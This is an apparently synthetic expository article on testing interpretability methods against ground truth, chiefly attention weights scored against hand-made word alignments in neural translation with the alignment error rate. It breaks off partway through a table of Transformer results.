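# Validating interpretability methods against tasks with human-annotated ground truth

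## Checking an explanation of a model against ground truth

Interpretability methods aim to explain why a neural network produced a given output. These explanations are hard to verify because the network's behaviour comes from numerical parameters adjusted during training, not from written rules that a reader could look up. To test a method, researchers need ground truth, which is an answer they know independently of the method. Nobody has ground truth for most questions about most models, but it exists for a few tasks. The oldest of these tasks comes from machine translation, where people mark by hand which word of a sentence corresponds to which word of its translation.

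One of the first neural translation models translated the English "the man" into French as *l' homme*. The model probably used both English words to choose *l'*, because French has several words for "the" (*le*, *la*, *les*, *l'*) and the choice depends on the noun. Here *l'* is correct because *homme* is singular and begins with a silent h; "the woman" would be *la femme*. Most bilingual readers would link *l'* to "the", but an explanation of the model that included only that link would probably be incomplete. Bahdanau, Cho and Bengio (2014) used this phrase in *Neural Machine Translation by Jointly Learning to Align and Translate* to argue that a strict word-to-word link is unhelpful for translation, and that their model did better by drawing on both English words.

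The output alone cannot show why a model translates "the" in "the man" as *l'*. The model could have learned the rule about nouns, stored "the man" as a single unit, or chosen *l'* because it is common in sentences of that kind. The parameters have no labels that would distinguish between these explanations. Bahdanau and colleagues relied on a set of numbers inside the model that seemed to show what it was using.

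### The translation model and its attention weights

Bahdanau and colleagues' model is an encoder-decoder, two networks trained together. The encoder turns the source sentence into vectors (lists of numbers), and the decoder writes the translation one word at a time, using those vectors and the words it has already written. Earlier encoder-decoders encoded the whole source sentence as one vector of fixed length, and their translations got much worse as sentences grew longer. Bahdanau and colleagues kept one vector per source word and gave the decoder a new weighted average of these vectors at every step, using weights called attention weights.

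For the French word at position $i$ and the English word at position $j$, the model computes

$$e_{ij} = a(s_{i-1}, h_j), \qquad \alpha_{ij} = \frac{\exp(e_{ij})}{\sum_k \exp(e_{ik})}, \qquad c_i = \sum_j \alpha_{ij}\, h_j .$$

Here $h_j$ is the encoder's vector for English word $j$, and $s_{i-1}$ is the decoder's internal state just before it writes French word $i$. A small network $a$ turns the two into a score, $e_{ij}$. The middle formula, the softmax, turns the scores into positive weights that sum to one. For example, scores of 2, 1 and 0 become weights of about 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09. The decoder then uses the weighted sum $c_i$, its updated state and the previous French word to give every word in its vocabulary a probability.

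The scoring network learns with the rest of the model from translated sentence pairs alone, without being trained on word links. Still, the weights for a whole sentence form a grid, with English words along one side and French words along the other, that looks very much like an alignment chart. Bahdanau and colleagues encouraged reading it as one when they treated $\alpha_{ij}$ as the probability that French word $i$ translates English word $j$.

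The formulas give two reasons to be careful. The first is that $h_j$ represents more than word $j$. The encoder processes the sentence in both directions, so each vector $h_j$ carries information about the whole sentence, especially the words near position $j$. A large weight at the position of "the" may therefore bring in information about "man".

The other is that the model computes its attention weights before it picks the next word. In *Saliency-driven Word Alignment Interpretation for Neural Machine Translation*, Ding, Xu and Koehn (2019) consider two possible translations of a sentence that diverge at some step, continuing with words that translate different source words. The explanation should differ between the two, but the attention weights at that step are identical because the model computed them before the translations diverged.

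Every layer of the Transformer, the architecture behind current language models, computes attention weights in parallel units called heads. To explain the model with these weights, a researcher must choose which ones to read and how to turn them into a statement about words. This procedure is called the readout, and two readouts of the same model can give conflicting explanations.

### Four other kinds of explanation

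Attention is only one possible way to explain a model. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026) surveys the methods that researchers now hope to use for safety work, such as finding deception that a model's outputs do not reveal. Four families of methods are relevant below.

Gradient saliency measures how strongly the probability of an output word responds to a small change in each input word. Ding and colleagues calculate a source word's score by multiplying the word's vector by the gradient of that probability with respect to the vector. The score depends on which output word the researcher asks about, so it avoids the timing problem of attention. It can also be positive or negative, so a word can count for or against the output.

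A probe is a small classifier, often a logistic regression, that researchers train on a model's activations (the numbers its layers output) to predict some property, such as whether a word is a noun. If the probe succeeds, the activations contain the information, but the model may not use it.

A sparse autoencoder is a second network, trained to reconstruct a model's activations as a sum of a few directions from a very large set. Researchers hope that each direction has one meaning. They or another model then name each direction based on the texts on which it is most active.

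Circuit-finding methods intervene on a model to find a circuit, a small part of the network meant to account for a particular behaviour. A researcher runs the model on a sentence, replaces one component's activation with its value on an altered version of the sentence, and measures how much the output changes. The circuit consists of the components and connections whose replacement substantially changes the output.

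Interpretability methods do not always agree, even within one family. In *Evaluating Saliency Methods for Neural Language Models*, Ding and Koehn (2021) applied three saliency methods to a language model's prediction of "are" as the next word after "U.S. companies wanting to expand in Europe". Each method produced a different explanation of which words mattered. The model, input and prediction were the same each time, so the differences came from the methods.

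A plausible result also gives little reassurance that an explanation is correct. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025), a position paper named after a brain-scanning study that found apparent social emotions in a dead fish, collects cases in which explanation methods return plausible results for networks with random parameters. It adds a small demonstration with 300 film-review sentences and a randomly initialised copy of the language model BERT. A probe on the network's activations predicted, to some degree, whether a review was positive, even though the network had learned nothing. Presumably the activations of a random network retain enough information about the wording for a classifier to use.

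### Plausibility and faithfulness

*Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems* (Jacovi and Goldberg, 2020) distinguishes between the plausibility and the faithfulness of an explanation. Plausibility is how convincing the explanation is to people, and faithfulness is how accurately it reflects the process by which the model reached its output. An explanation can have either without the other, and Jacovi and Goldberg think that plausible but unfaithful explanations might be the worst combination. In their example, a judge sees a model's prediction that a defendant will reoffend, along with an explanation, and assumes the explanation shows how the model actually reached its prediction.

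They also showed that an explanation can be useful without being faithful. A system could highlight random content words whenever the model is right and random punctuation marks whenever it is wrong. Users would soon learn to trust the answers with highlighted content words, and their decisions would improve, even though every highlight would misrepresent what the model had used.

Jacovi and Goldberg argue that tests of faithfulness should never involve human judgements of an explanation's quality or human gold labels. People cannot judge whether an explanation is faithful, because if they already understood the model, they would not need an explanation. Gold labels record what a model *should* rely on, but a method ought to explain a model's mistakes as well as its successes, and the model may have relied on something else when it made a mistake.

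The rule is right as a default, but applied literally it would disqualify word alignment and every other hand-labelled test. It has an exception when researchers have separate evidence that a model relies on the cue that people marked. In that case the marks describe the model too, so agreement with them is evidence of faithfulness. Without that evidence, agreement shows only plausibility. Jacovi and Goldberg likewise regard the inherent interpretability of attention as a claim that needs to be tested like any other.

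They did not expect any method to pass perfectly. An explanation is simpler than the model it explains, so it must differ from the model on some inputs, and a determined critic will find them. They asked instead for degrees of faithfulness, such as whether an explanation is faithful enough for a particular model and task, or on a particular region of inputs. A numerical score against an answer key suits this approach well, provided the score measures the right thing.

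### Where ground truth can come from

The most familiar source of ground truth is human annotation, in which people mark the answer in each example under written guidelines. Examples include word alignments and corpora in which people highlight the passage that makes a comment toxic. These annotations cover ordinary language and exist before anyone runs a model. But they describe the text and its readers, and it takes a further argument to treat them as facts about a model. They can also differ in form from the explanation being tested. *Word Alignment in the Era of Deep Learning* (Li, 2022) points out that nobody can sensibly ask people to assign fractional weights to pairs of words. Annotators mark a link or no link, while attention gives weights such as 0.67 and 0.24. A rule has to convert one into the other before they can be compared, so the test result depends partly on that rule.

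Researchers can also create ground truth by building or training a model so that they know the answer in advance. *Pando* (2026) is a recent testbed whose models learn to follow a known decision tree. *A Synthetic Ground-Truth Framework for the Evaluation of Explainable AI Methods* (2026) constructs synthetic answers for simple images, tables and time series, and reports significant limitations in the nine widely used methods it tested. An answer key made this way describes the model itself, which is a large advantage over human annotation. However, training a network on a rule determines its outputs on the training examples, but not how it computes them. An investigator may also be able to get the planted answer easily by asking the model. *Pando* therefore scores a method by how much it improves predictions of the model's behaviour over a black-box baseline that uses prompting alone.

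The remaining source is intervention. Change something, and watch the output. In the opening example a researcher could replace "man" with "woman" and see whether *l'* becomes *la*. If it does, the article depends on the noun, whatever any annotator marked. Barez and colleagues write the version for internal components as

$$s_S(x) = M\big(f(x)\big) - M\big(f(x_{[S \leftarrow \tilde h]})\big),$$

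where $f$ is the model, $x$ the input, $M$ a measure of the output such as the score of the correct word, and $S$ the set of components whose activations the researcher overwrites with reference values $\tilde h$. They treat this effect as the ground truth for attribution. If a method assigns importance scores to components, one checks whether the scores rise and fall with the measured effects.

Of the three, intervention comes closest to a direct test of faithfulness, but a part of the input or network can matter even when intervening on it has no effect. In "Those dogs bark", for example, both "those" and "dogs" mark the subject as plural. The verb should stay plural if either word is deleted, so a test that deletes one word at a time would suggest that neither matters. Jacovi and Goldberg trace such deletion tests to an assumption that the parts of an input contribute independently, which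 they list without endorsing. Networks have similar redundancy, and when a researcher disables one component, others sometimes compensate. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* argues that this is why several incompatible circuits can each pass as the explanation of one behaviour. The choice of replacement values $\tilde h$ can also change the result.

Every source of ground truth rests on assumptions, and these fail in different places. In *Rigorous Interpretation Is a Form of Evaluation*, Lee, Liu and colleagues (2026) ask that interpretability claims be falsifiable, reproducible and predictive. "The model attended to the noun" does not meet that standard, at least not yet, while "the model used the noun" meets it once someone adds what should happen when the noun changes.

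### What a mismatch can mean

Ding and colleagues named three possible causes of disagreement between an explanation method's output for a translation model and word links marked by hand. The model may not have learned the correspondence between the words, the method may have failed to recover a correspondence the model did learn, or the correspondence may be ambiguous, so that a different annotator would have marked it differently. They said they could not separate these causes in their own results.

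Leave ambiguity aside for a moment and call the word that the annotators marked the gold cue. Four cases remain.

| | Method reports the gold cue | Method reports something else |
|---|---|---|
| **Model uses the gold cue** | Match; explanation right | Mismatch; explanation wrong |
| **Model does not use the gold cue** | Match; explanation wrong | Mismatch; explanation may be right |

Scoring an explanation against gold annotations distinguishes the left column from the right, but not the top row from the bottom. Judging faithfulness requires both distinctions.

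A little arithmetic shows how badly this can go. Let $u$ be the share of examples on which the model really uses the gold cue. Let $r_1$ be the rate at which the method reports the cue when the model uses it, and $r_0$ the rate when the model does not. The score against annotation is then

$$\text{score} = u\,r_1 + (1-u)\,r_0,$$

while the share of examples on which the method is right about the cue is

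$$\text{correct} = u\,r_1 + (1-u)(1-r_0).$$

Scoring against human annotation can rank a less accurate method above a more accurate one. If $u = 0.6$, a method with $r_1 = 0.9$ and $r_0 = 0.1$ scores 58 percent against the annotation but is correct about the model 90 percent of the time. A method that ignores the model and always names the word a person would have marked scores 100 percent but is correct only 60 percent of the time.

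The gap between the two quantities is $(1-u)(2r_0-1)$, which is at most $1-u$. This bound quantifies the exception to Jacovi and Goldberg's rule. If evidence shows that the model uses the gold cue on at least 95 percent of examples, the score is off by at most five percentage points. Without such evidence, the score could be off by nearly any amount. The evidence must come from something other than the method under test, which in practice means construction or intervention. Task accuracy is not enough, since a model can often reach the right output without using the gold cue.

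Some comparisons are informative even when $u$ is unknown. Ding and colleagues applied two methods to the same German-English Transformer and the same hand-marked links. Attention weights gave an alignment error rate (a standard score on which 0 is perfect) of 53.4 percent, and a smoothed form of saliency gave 36.4 percent. Because the model and the annotation were the same, the 17-point difference is due to the methods. A large part of attention's error is therefore not evidence that the model failed to learn which words correspond. Good scores are more informative than bad ones because saliency has no access to the human links, so if it recovers them, the correspondence is probably in the model. Luck should be ruled out first, since English and French word order is largely parallel, as Bahdanau and colleagues noticed in their charts, and a rule that links each word to the word in the same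 position would get a fair number of links right without any model.

Ambiguity is harder to get rid of, because it is in the human annotations themselves. If an annotator correctly links *l'* to "the", a method that also reports "man" scores lower, even though it may be describing the model correctly. For this reason Ding and colleagues, who relied largely on word-alignment scores in their own paper, advised others to be wary of word alignment as a benchmark for saliency methods. They suggested tasks with a clearer answer, such as subject-verb agreement.

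Even for subject-verb agreement, the human annotation can be incomplete. Ding and Koehn gave the example of a model that reads "At the polling station people" and predicts "vote". The annotation marks only "people", the subject that makes the verb plural. But "polling station" makes "vote" likelier than "sing", so highlighting it is not a mistake when the method is explaining why the model chose this verb and not just why the verb is plural. To make the model's task match the annotation, Ding and Koehn replaced its final layer with one that predicts only whether the verb is singular or plural.

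## Gold word alignments and the first tests of attention

People aligned words by hand long before attention weights existed. Statistical machine translation, the approach that neural models replaced, built its tables of phrase translations from sentences whose words a program had aligned. To measure how good these alignments were, developers asked annotators to link the words of a few hundred sentence pairs and scored the programs against those links. Neural translation models later produced grids of attention weights that looked like alignments, and researchers reused the same annotated sentence pairs as ground truth for the weights.

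### Sure and possible links

Och and Ney (2003) acknowledged in *A Systematic Comparison of Various Statistical Alignment Models* that it is often a matter of opinion which words correspond. The hard cases are idioms, free translations, and function words that one language needs and the other omits. Their guidelines therefore had annotators label a link "sure" if they considered it unambiguous and "possible" if a reasonable person might or might not draw it. In the formulas below, $S$ is the set of sure links and $P$ is the set of all acceptable links, including the sure ones.

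*AER* (Vilar, Popović and Ney, 2006) contains a typical example of a word alignment that is hard to annotate. A German question begins with *wie sieht es* and ends with *aus*, and its English translation begins with "how about". German splits the verb *aussehen* in two, so *aus* belongs with the opening words, and the whole phrase means "how about". It is debatable whether *aus* alone corresponds to "about", and the annotators marked that link as possible.

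Two people usually annotate each sentence pair. In Och and Ney's procedure, each annotator sees where the other disagreed and can revise. The final gold set keeps a link as sure only if both annotators called it sure, and keeps every link that either of them called possible:

$$S = S_1 \cap S_2, \qquad P = P_1 \cup P_2 .$$

Any disagreement that survives the revision therefore stays in the gold set, as possible links.

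Tests of neural translation models mostly use three gold sets. The German-English set has 508 sentence pairs from the proceedings of the European Parliament. In *What does Attention in Neural Machine Translation Pay Attention to?*, Ghader and Monz (2017) count 10,534 links in it, 91 percent of them sure. RWTH Aachen distributes the set on its page *Gold Alignment for the Europarl German-English Corpus*. Vilar and colleagues, who worked at the same university, describe picking 508 sentence pairs at random from that corpus and aligning them by hand, so this is almost certainly their set.

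The French-English set has 447 sentence pairs from Canadian parliamentary debates, with links by Och and Ney. In *Measuring Word Alignment Quality for Statistical Machine Translation*, Fraser and Marcu (2007) used a slightly larger version of 484 pairs and counted 19,222 possible links, of which only 4,376 (23 percent) are sure. The Romanian-English set has 248 pairs and dates from a competition between seven teams, which Mihalcea and Pedersen (2003) describe in *An Evaluation Exercise for Word Alignment*. The workshop's data page, HLT/NAACL's *Building and Using Parallel Texts*, credits Mihalcea and Pedersen with making the set's links.

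The gap between 91 and 23 percent is probably due more to differences in annotation practice than to differences between German and French. Fraser and Marcu re-annotated the first 110 French-English sentences under guidelines that allow only sure links, and marked 2,292 links, about 21 per sentence. Och and Ney's annotation averages 9 sure links and 40 possible ones per sentence. An ordinary sentence of parliamentary debate could therefore have 9, 21 or 40 correct links, depending on the annotation instructions.

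*Annotated Guidelines and Building Reference Corpus for Myanmar-English Word Alignment* (2019) measures agreement between two annotators as $2I/(A_1 + A_2)$, where $A_1$ and $A_2$ are the numbers of links each annotator drew and $I$ is the number they share. If each draws 20 links and they share 18, agreement is 0.9. In that project, four annotators voted on whether each link was sure or possible. Ties counted as possible, and only 29 percent of the 7,486 links ended up sure.

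*MultiMUC* (2024) reports agreement between two annotators on 50 texts per language, using Cohen's kappa, which corrects for chance agreement. The annotators counted as agreeing on an English word only if they linked it to exactly the same foreign words. Kappa was very high, at 0.98 for Farsi and 0.87 for Chinese. However, the annotators were correcting existing alignments, and two people will agree more when they start from the same draft than when they align the words from scratch.

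### Alignment error rate

Let $A$ be the set of links that a method proposes. Och and Ney score it by

$$\text{precision} = \frac{|A \cap P|}{|A|}, \qquad \text{recall} = \frac{|A \cap S|}{|S|}, \qquad \text{AER} = 1 - \frac{|A \cap S| + |A \cap P|}{|A| + |S|} .$$

A proposed link counts as an error only if it is not marked possible, and a missing link counts as an error only if it is marked sure. Suppose a method proposes 6 links for a sentence whose gold annotation has 7 possible links, including 5 sure ones. Four of the proposed links are sure, and one is possible but not sure. Then $|A \cap S| = 4$, $|A \cap P| = 5$, and the alignment error rate is $1 - (4 + 5)/(6 + 5) \approx 0.18$.

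If the method then proposes the missing sure link as its seventh link, AER falls to 8 percent. If it proposes the remaining possible link instead, AER falls only slightly, to 17 percent. If it proposes a wrong link, AER rises to 25 percent.

Och and Ney report that each annotator's own sure links have an AER of 0 against the merged gold set. This follows from the way they merged the annotations. If $A = S_1$, then $|A \cap S| = |S|$ because every link in $S$ is also in $S_1$, and $|A \cap P| = |A|$ because every link in $S_1$ is also in $P$. The fraction in the AER formula is therefore exactly 1, and the AER is 0, however much the two annotators disagreed.

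The more serious problem Fraser and Marcu found is that AER does not penalise an imbalance between precision and recall when some links are only possible. The F-measure, which is the usual way to combine precision and recall and from which Och and Ney derived AER, does penalise it. Fraser and Marcu compare two alignments, each with 100 proposed links, against 100 sure links. The first has precision and recall of 0.50, and the second has precision of 0.75 and recall of 0.25. The F-measure is 0.50 for the first and 0.375 for the second, but AER is 50 percent for both.

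A method can therefore get a good AER by proposing only a few safe links. On the French-English set, a program that output only the 4,376 sure links would have an AER of 0 while omitting 77 percent of the links that annotators considered acceptable. In an online note, Fraser reports that in practice, systems tuned to minimise AER tend to predict very few links, and reach error rates as low as 5 percent on that set.

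Fraser and Marcu also asked whether a better AER leads to better translations. They produced alignments of varying quality by giving an aligner more or less data, built a statistical translation system from each alignment, and scored the translations with BLEU, which measures overlap with human translations. AER explained only 16 percent of the variation in BLEU ($r^2 = 0.16$). An F-measure that weighted recall much more heavily than precision explained 80 percent. They recommended abandoning AER and annotating only sure links.

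Researchers who test attention have mostly continued to use AER. Its correlation with BLEU matters less to them because they are not building a translation system from the links, but its bias towards few links still affects their results. The size of this effect depends on the gold set. If every link is sure, AER is exactly one minus the balanced F-measure and the bias disappears. The German-English set comes close to this, with 91 percent sure links, so the bias affects its scores least. Low error rates on the French-English set are partly due to its many possible links.

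Vilar and colleagues also found that AER and translation quality could diverge, but they came to a different conclusion about AER. They deliberately made alignments worse in ways that suited the translation system using them. One change deleted links far from their neighbours, such as the link between *aus* and "about", which prevented the system from learning the useful pair *wie sieht es* and "how about". AER rose from 20.8 to 24.2 percent, while BLEU rose from 24.6 to 24.8. A different change, made for another type of system, raised AER to 26.4 percent and improved that system's BLEU from 18.2 to 19.4. The second gain is more convincing, because the first is too small to mean much and other measures of translation quality did not improve with it.

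They still defended AER as a measure of alignment quality, because people inspecting the alignments can see that a lower AER goes with better links. They attributed the problem to a mismatch between correct links and what an imperfect translation system could use.

### GIZA++ and fast-align

Tests of attention usually include a statistical aligner for comparison. The best known is GIZA++, which Och and Ney describe. It learns from translated sentence pairs, without any hand-drawn links, by treating the alignment as a hidden variable that explains how one sentence gave rise to the other. In the simplest version, IBM Model 1, the probability of a foreign sentence $f$ with alignment $a$, given an English sentence $e$, is proportional to

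$$\prod_j p(f_j \mid e_{a_j}),$$

where $a_j$ is the position of the English word linked to foreign word $j$. Knowing the alignments would make it easy to estimate the word probabilities, and knowing the word probabilities would make it easy to find the alignments. The program knows neither, so it starts with a guess and alternates between the two.

In a corpus of two sentence pairs, *das Haus* / "the house" and *das Buch* / "the book", every link is equally likely at first, so *Haus* links to "the" and "house" with probability 1/2 each. But "the" also occurs with *Buch*, so its probability is spread over more German words than that of "house". After one round of re-estimation, the probability that *Haus* links to "house" rises to 2/3, and after another to about 0.74. With millions of sentences, the same process correctly matches most of the vocabulary.

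Model 1 ignores word order. Model 2 adds a probability for each pair of positions. Fast-align, the other common baseline, is a faster version of Model 2. GIZA++ adds a component that models how far the link jumps from one word to the next, since neighbouring words tend to have neighbouring translations. Another component models how many words each word produces, which helps with words like *übermorgen*, German for "the day after tomorrow".

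These models allow each word on one side only one link, so in one direction they cannot connect *Zahnarzttermin* to both words of "dentist's appointment". The usual solution is to run the aligner in both directions and combine the results. Links found in both directions are very reliable but incomplete, and there are standard rules for adding some of the links found in only one direction.

Ding and colleagues list the following error rates, with both directions combined.

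| Gold set | Sentence pairs with gold links | Sentence pairs for training | fast-align AER | GIZA++ AER |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| German-English | 508 | 1.9 million | 27.0% | 21.4% |
| French-English | 447 | 1.1 million | 10.5% | 5.9% |
| Romanian-English | 248 | 0.4 million | 32.1% | 27.9% |

In the same comparison, attention weights from a recurrent translation model (one that processes a sentence one word at a time while updating an internal state) have an AER of 36.9 percent on German-English, much worse than GIZA++. GIZA++ produces its links without using the translation model, so they would score better than attention as an explanation of that model even though they contain no information about it.

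Statistical aligners are still useful here because they show how much of the gold annotation can be predicted from the text. Li lists aligners up to 2022, and the best of them on German-English, which was trained on supplied alignments, had an error rate of 11.4 percent. Inconsistent annotation therefore cannot account for more than about 11 points of any method's error on this set. Other annotation conventions could still be reasonable, since an aligner trained on alignments can learn conventions that an explanation of a translation model need not follow.

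### Forced and free decoding

The gold links connect a source sentence to a human translation, but a model usually produces a different translation. Luong, Pham and Manning (2015), in *Effective Approaches to Attention-based Neural Machine Translation*, give the example of an English sentence that describes an enjoyable flight as "not incompatible with safety and security". The human translator wrote *nicht im Widerspruch zur Sicherheit* ("not in contradiction to safety"), while their model used *nicht* and *unvereinbar* ("incompatible"). If annotators had linked *Widerspruch* to "incompatible", that link would not apply to the model's sentence, which does not contain *Widerspruch*.

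Ideally, people would annotate the model's own translations. Ding and colleagues considered this too expensive because every new model would need new annotation, so they used two substitutes.

In forced decoding, the researcher makes the model produce the human translation. At each step, the model receives the translator's previous words in place of its own output, and the researcher extracts an explanation for the translator's next word. The researcher can then compare these explanations directly with the gold links. However, the explained word may be one that the model assigned a low probability and would never have produced on its own.

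Attention poses an extra difficulty here because a model like Bahdanau and colleagues' computes its weights before it picks the next word. In the example above, Luong and colleagues' model followed *nicht* with *mit* ("with"), whereas the human translator followed it with *im* ("in the"). If a model like Bahdanau and colleagues' preferred *mit* there, its weights would reflect preparation to produce *mit*, but forced decoding would compare them with the gold links of *im*.

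In free decoding, the researcher explains a translation that the model wrote itself. This translation has no gold links, so Ding and colleagues made a reference automatically. They ran an aligner in both directions and treated the links found both times as sure and the rest as possible. The explanations concern words the model chose, but the reference contains the aligner's mistakes, so a method could lose points for correct links that the aligner got wrong.

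For a recurrent model translating German into English, attention had an AER of 42.8 percent under forced decoding and 33.6 percent under free decoding. Ding and colleagues offer two reasons for the drop: the model is more confident about its own words, and its translations are more literal than a human's, which makes them easier to align. The way they built the reference probably contributed too. Every link that the aligner found in only one direction counts as possible, so neither proposing nor omitting it is an error. The two error rates are therefore not on the same scale, and the 9-point gap does not measure how much forcing disturbs the model.

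The spread of the attention weights over the source sentence is a better indication because it does not depend on any reference. Ding and colleagues measured it by entropy, which is 0 when all the weight falls on one word and grows as the weight spreads. Entropy was slightly higher under forced decoding (1.75) than under free decoding (1.65). The small difference supports the usual practice of forcing the model and scoring it against gold links.

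### From pictures to scores

The first evidence that attention resembles alignment was four charts of attention weights from Bahdanau and colleagues. One showed a sentence they picked, and the other three showed sentences drawn at random from test sentences of 10 to 20 words with no unknown words. In one chart, the model translates "European Economic Area" as *zone économique européenne*, reversing the word order. The weights for *zone* fall on "Area", and those for the next two words move back through the English phrase one word at a time, which a rule that matched words by position could not do.

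The charts used the model's own translations and had no gold links, so readers had to judge the match by eye and could easily miss errors. Li later pointed out that in one of the charts, the English "said" has nearly equal weights for the French *dit* and a full stop.

Luong and colleagues noted that nobody had yet assessed such alignments as a whole. They computed AER on the 508 German-English sentence pairs, translating from English into German under forced decoding, and linked each German word to the English word with the largest attention weight. They tested both global and local attention models. The global model assigns weights across the whole source sentence, and the version they scored computes those weights from the decoder's state alone. The local models attend only to a window of ten words on each side of a central position. One sets the centre to the position number of the current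 output word, and the other predicts it.

| Model | BLEU on news text | AER |
|---|---|---|
| Global attention | 19.3 | 39% |
| Local attention, centre at the same position | 20.4 | 34% |
| Local attention, predicted centre | 20.9 | 36% |
| Eight models combined | 23.0 | 34% |
| Berkeley Aligner (statistical) | – | 32% |

Luong and colleagues concluded that attention was comparable to a statistical aligner. They published attention charts next to the gold links for the same sentence, so readers could see where the two differed. Their combined model translates much better than any single model, but its AER is no better than that of the simplest local model. They took this as further evidence that alignment scores and translation quality are only loosely related.

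The global model's result is a reason to be cautious about these scores. It computes its weights without comparing the source words with one another, yet it is only 5 points behind the best model. This suggests that similar word order accounts for a good part of the score, although it is not quite a test of position alone, because the decoder's state contains some information about the source sentence. Neither Luong and colleagues nor Ghader and Monz report the AER of a purely positional rule, which would have shown how much of the score comes from word order.

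Luong and colleagues also had to decide which output word each set of weights belongs to. In most of their designs, the model computes its weights after receiving the previous output word, and they assigned the weights to that word instead of the next one. For the global model in the table, they assigned the weights to the next word. This choice doesn't change the weights, but it shifts the links by one word.

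In *Six Challenges for Neural Machine Translation*, Koehn and Knowles (2017) reported a marked shift of one word. They let six of the University of Edinburgh's translation models translate freely, then compared the attention weights with the output of fast-align, not with gold links. Their match score is the share of output words for which the source word with the largest weight is the one fast-align chose. A second score adds up the attention weight on the words fast-align chose. Because the models split rare words into pieces, Koehn and Knowles added the weights of a source word's pieces and averaged those of an output word's pieces.

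Five of the six models had match scores between 72.5 and 78.0 percent, but the German-to-English model scored 14.9 percent. In the example Koehn and Knowles printed, every link was off by one position. The English-to-German model scored 77.2 percent, and both models translated well. Koehn and Knowles had no intuitive explanation for the divergence, but they had seen one as large with other training data.

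Even 78 percent is hard to interpret, because fast-align makes many mistakes and a perfect set of links would not match it completely. The German-English model's 14.9 percent is more informative, because its translations show that it had learned which words correspond, and the mismatches follow a regular pattern. The match score and AER both treat each link as right or wrong, so they cannot distinguish a grid that is shifted by one word from a grid of random weights. A different readout would recover most of the links from the shifted grid but not from the random one.

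### Nouns, verbs and what a better score means

Ghader and Monz did the first detailed comparison of attention with gold links. They trained two German-to-English models on 4.2 million sentence pairs and tested them on the 508 German-English pairs. The first, which they call non-recurrent, computes attention weights at each step without information about earlier attention. The second, called input-feeding, passes the result of each attention step to the next, so it has a record of what it has already covered. They took the source word with the largest weight as the link and found an AER of 60 percent for the non-recurrent model and 37 percent for input-feeding, compared with 31 percent for GIZA++. The input-feeding model also translated the same sentences better, with a BLEU score of 27.2 compared with 23.9.

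The GIZA++ baseline was unusually weak in the test where attention came within 6 points of it. Vilar and colleagues and Ding and colleagues both give GIZA++ an AER of about 21 percent on this gold set. The Berkeley Aligner has an AER of 32 percent in Luong and colleagues' test but 20.5 percent in Li's list. These papers use different data and settings, so the figures are not strictly comparable, but the early impression that attention nearly matched the statistical aligners owed a lot to how those aligners were run.

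Ding and colleagues' own recurrent model had a much larger gap. They attributed this mainly to splitting words into pieces, which Ghader and Monz had not done. The gap was larger still for Transformers, whose attention weights are even noisier.

AER uses only the largest weight for each output word. Ghader and Monz wanted to use all of them, so they turned the gold links into weights. If annotators linked output word $i$ to $n$ source words, each of those gets a gold weight $g_{ij} = 1/n$ and all others get 0. The attention loss for the word is the cross-entropy

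$$L_i = -\sum_j g_{ij} \log \alpha_{ij},$$

where $\alpha_{ij}$ is the attention weight on source word $j$. Suppose the weights over three source words are 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09. If the only gold link is to the first word, the loss in natural logarithms is $-\log 0.67$, or 0.40. If the gold links are to the first two words, it is 0.91. On the whole gold set, the average loss was 0.46 for the non-recurrent model and 0.25 for input-feeding, the same order as AER.

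Under this conversion, a word with two gold links cannot have a loss below 0.69, even if its attention weights are exactly 0.5 and 0.5. When annotators left an output word unlinked, Ghader and Monz treated it as linked to every source word. The loss for such a word is therefore lowest when attention spreads evenly over the source sentence, although the annotators meant only that the word had no counterpart.

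Ghader and Monz then split the results of the input-feeding model by part of speech. Nouns had the lowest attention loss, and the loss for verbs was almost twice as high. On average, 68 percent of the attention weight for a noun fell on words with a gold link, compared with 49 percent for a verb and 73 percent for a number. Verbs average only slightly more gold links than nouns (1.2 against 1.1), so the conversion explains little of the difference. The rest of a verb's attention went to other words in the sentence, including its subject, objects and auxiliary verbs.

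The word prediction loss, which is low when the model gives the correct next word a high probability, was lower for verbs than for nouns. If good translation required attention to follow the gold links, the loss should have been higher for verbs. Ghader and Monz also checked, within each part of speech, whether words with a higher attention loss had a higher prediction loss. The correlation was fairly high for nouns and low for verbs. They concluded that translating a verb requires attention to other parts of the source sentence, and that attention does not have to follow the alignment.

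The comparison between nouns and verbs is weaker evidence than it appears, because nouns include names and technical terms, many of them rare, which may be harder to predict regardless of where the model attends. The correlation within verbs avoids this problem. It shows that verbs are not predicted noticeably worse when attention departs from the gold links, but it doesn't show that the departure helps.

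Still, this is enough to undermine the assumption that closer to gold is better. When Ghader and Monz compared two models, the one closer to the gold links translated better. Within that model, however, being closer to gold went with better translation for nouns but not for verbs. A single AER averages over both. Someone could lower it by changing the readout to always link each verb to its dictionary counterpart, but the resulting explanation would leave out the subject and object even if the model had used them. Nouns and numbers offer a fairer test than verbs because the model is more likely to rely on the gold-linked word, so it would make sense to report their scores separately.

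For verbs, Ghader and Monz inferred that the model uses the subject and object because attention falls on them. This inference is circular, however, because whether attention shows what a model uses is the question under test. They did not test the inference directly by changing the subject or object of the source sentence and measuring whether the probability of the correct verb changes.

Other groups had come closest to an intervention by training translation models to make their attention follow a statistical aligner's output. Ghader and Monz describe the results as mixed. In one case, the training helped considerably with e-commerce text, which is full of product names the model had never seen, but hardly at all with other text. This fits Ghader and Monz's account, since a product name usually has one counterpart in the source sentence and the model needs little else to translate it.

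## Attention in Transformer translation models

The recurrent models that Ghader and Monz studied produce one grid of attention weights per sentence pair, whereas a Transformer produces one for every head in every decoder layer. A common small configuration with six decoder layers and four heads per layer produces 24 grids. The architecture gives no reason to treat any one of them as the explanation.

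Researchers who examined different grids of attention weights reached opposite conclusions about attention. Ding and colleagues (2019) concluded that attention weights alone do not give clean word alignments. Chen, Liu and colleagues (2020), in *Accurate Word Alignment Induction from Neural Machine Translation*, concluded that the weights are sufficient if read from the right layer at the right step. Both groups used the same small configuration, the same amount of training text and the same 508 German-English sentence pairs with gold word alignments.

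### One gold set, many scores

Kobayashi and colleagues (2020), in *Attention is Not Only a Weight*, also trained this configuration and scored it on the same 508 pairs. The table lists German-to-English results from all three groups under forced decoding. "Prediction" means the researchers read the model at the step where it predicts the word they want to explain. "One step later" means they read it after feeding that word back into the decoder.

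| Study | Readout | Decoder layer | Step | AER |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ding and colleagues | Attention weights | 6 (last) | Prediction | 53.4% |
| Ding and colleagues | Plain gradient saliency | – | Prediction | 77.7% |
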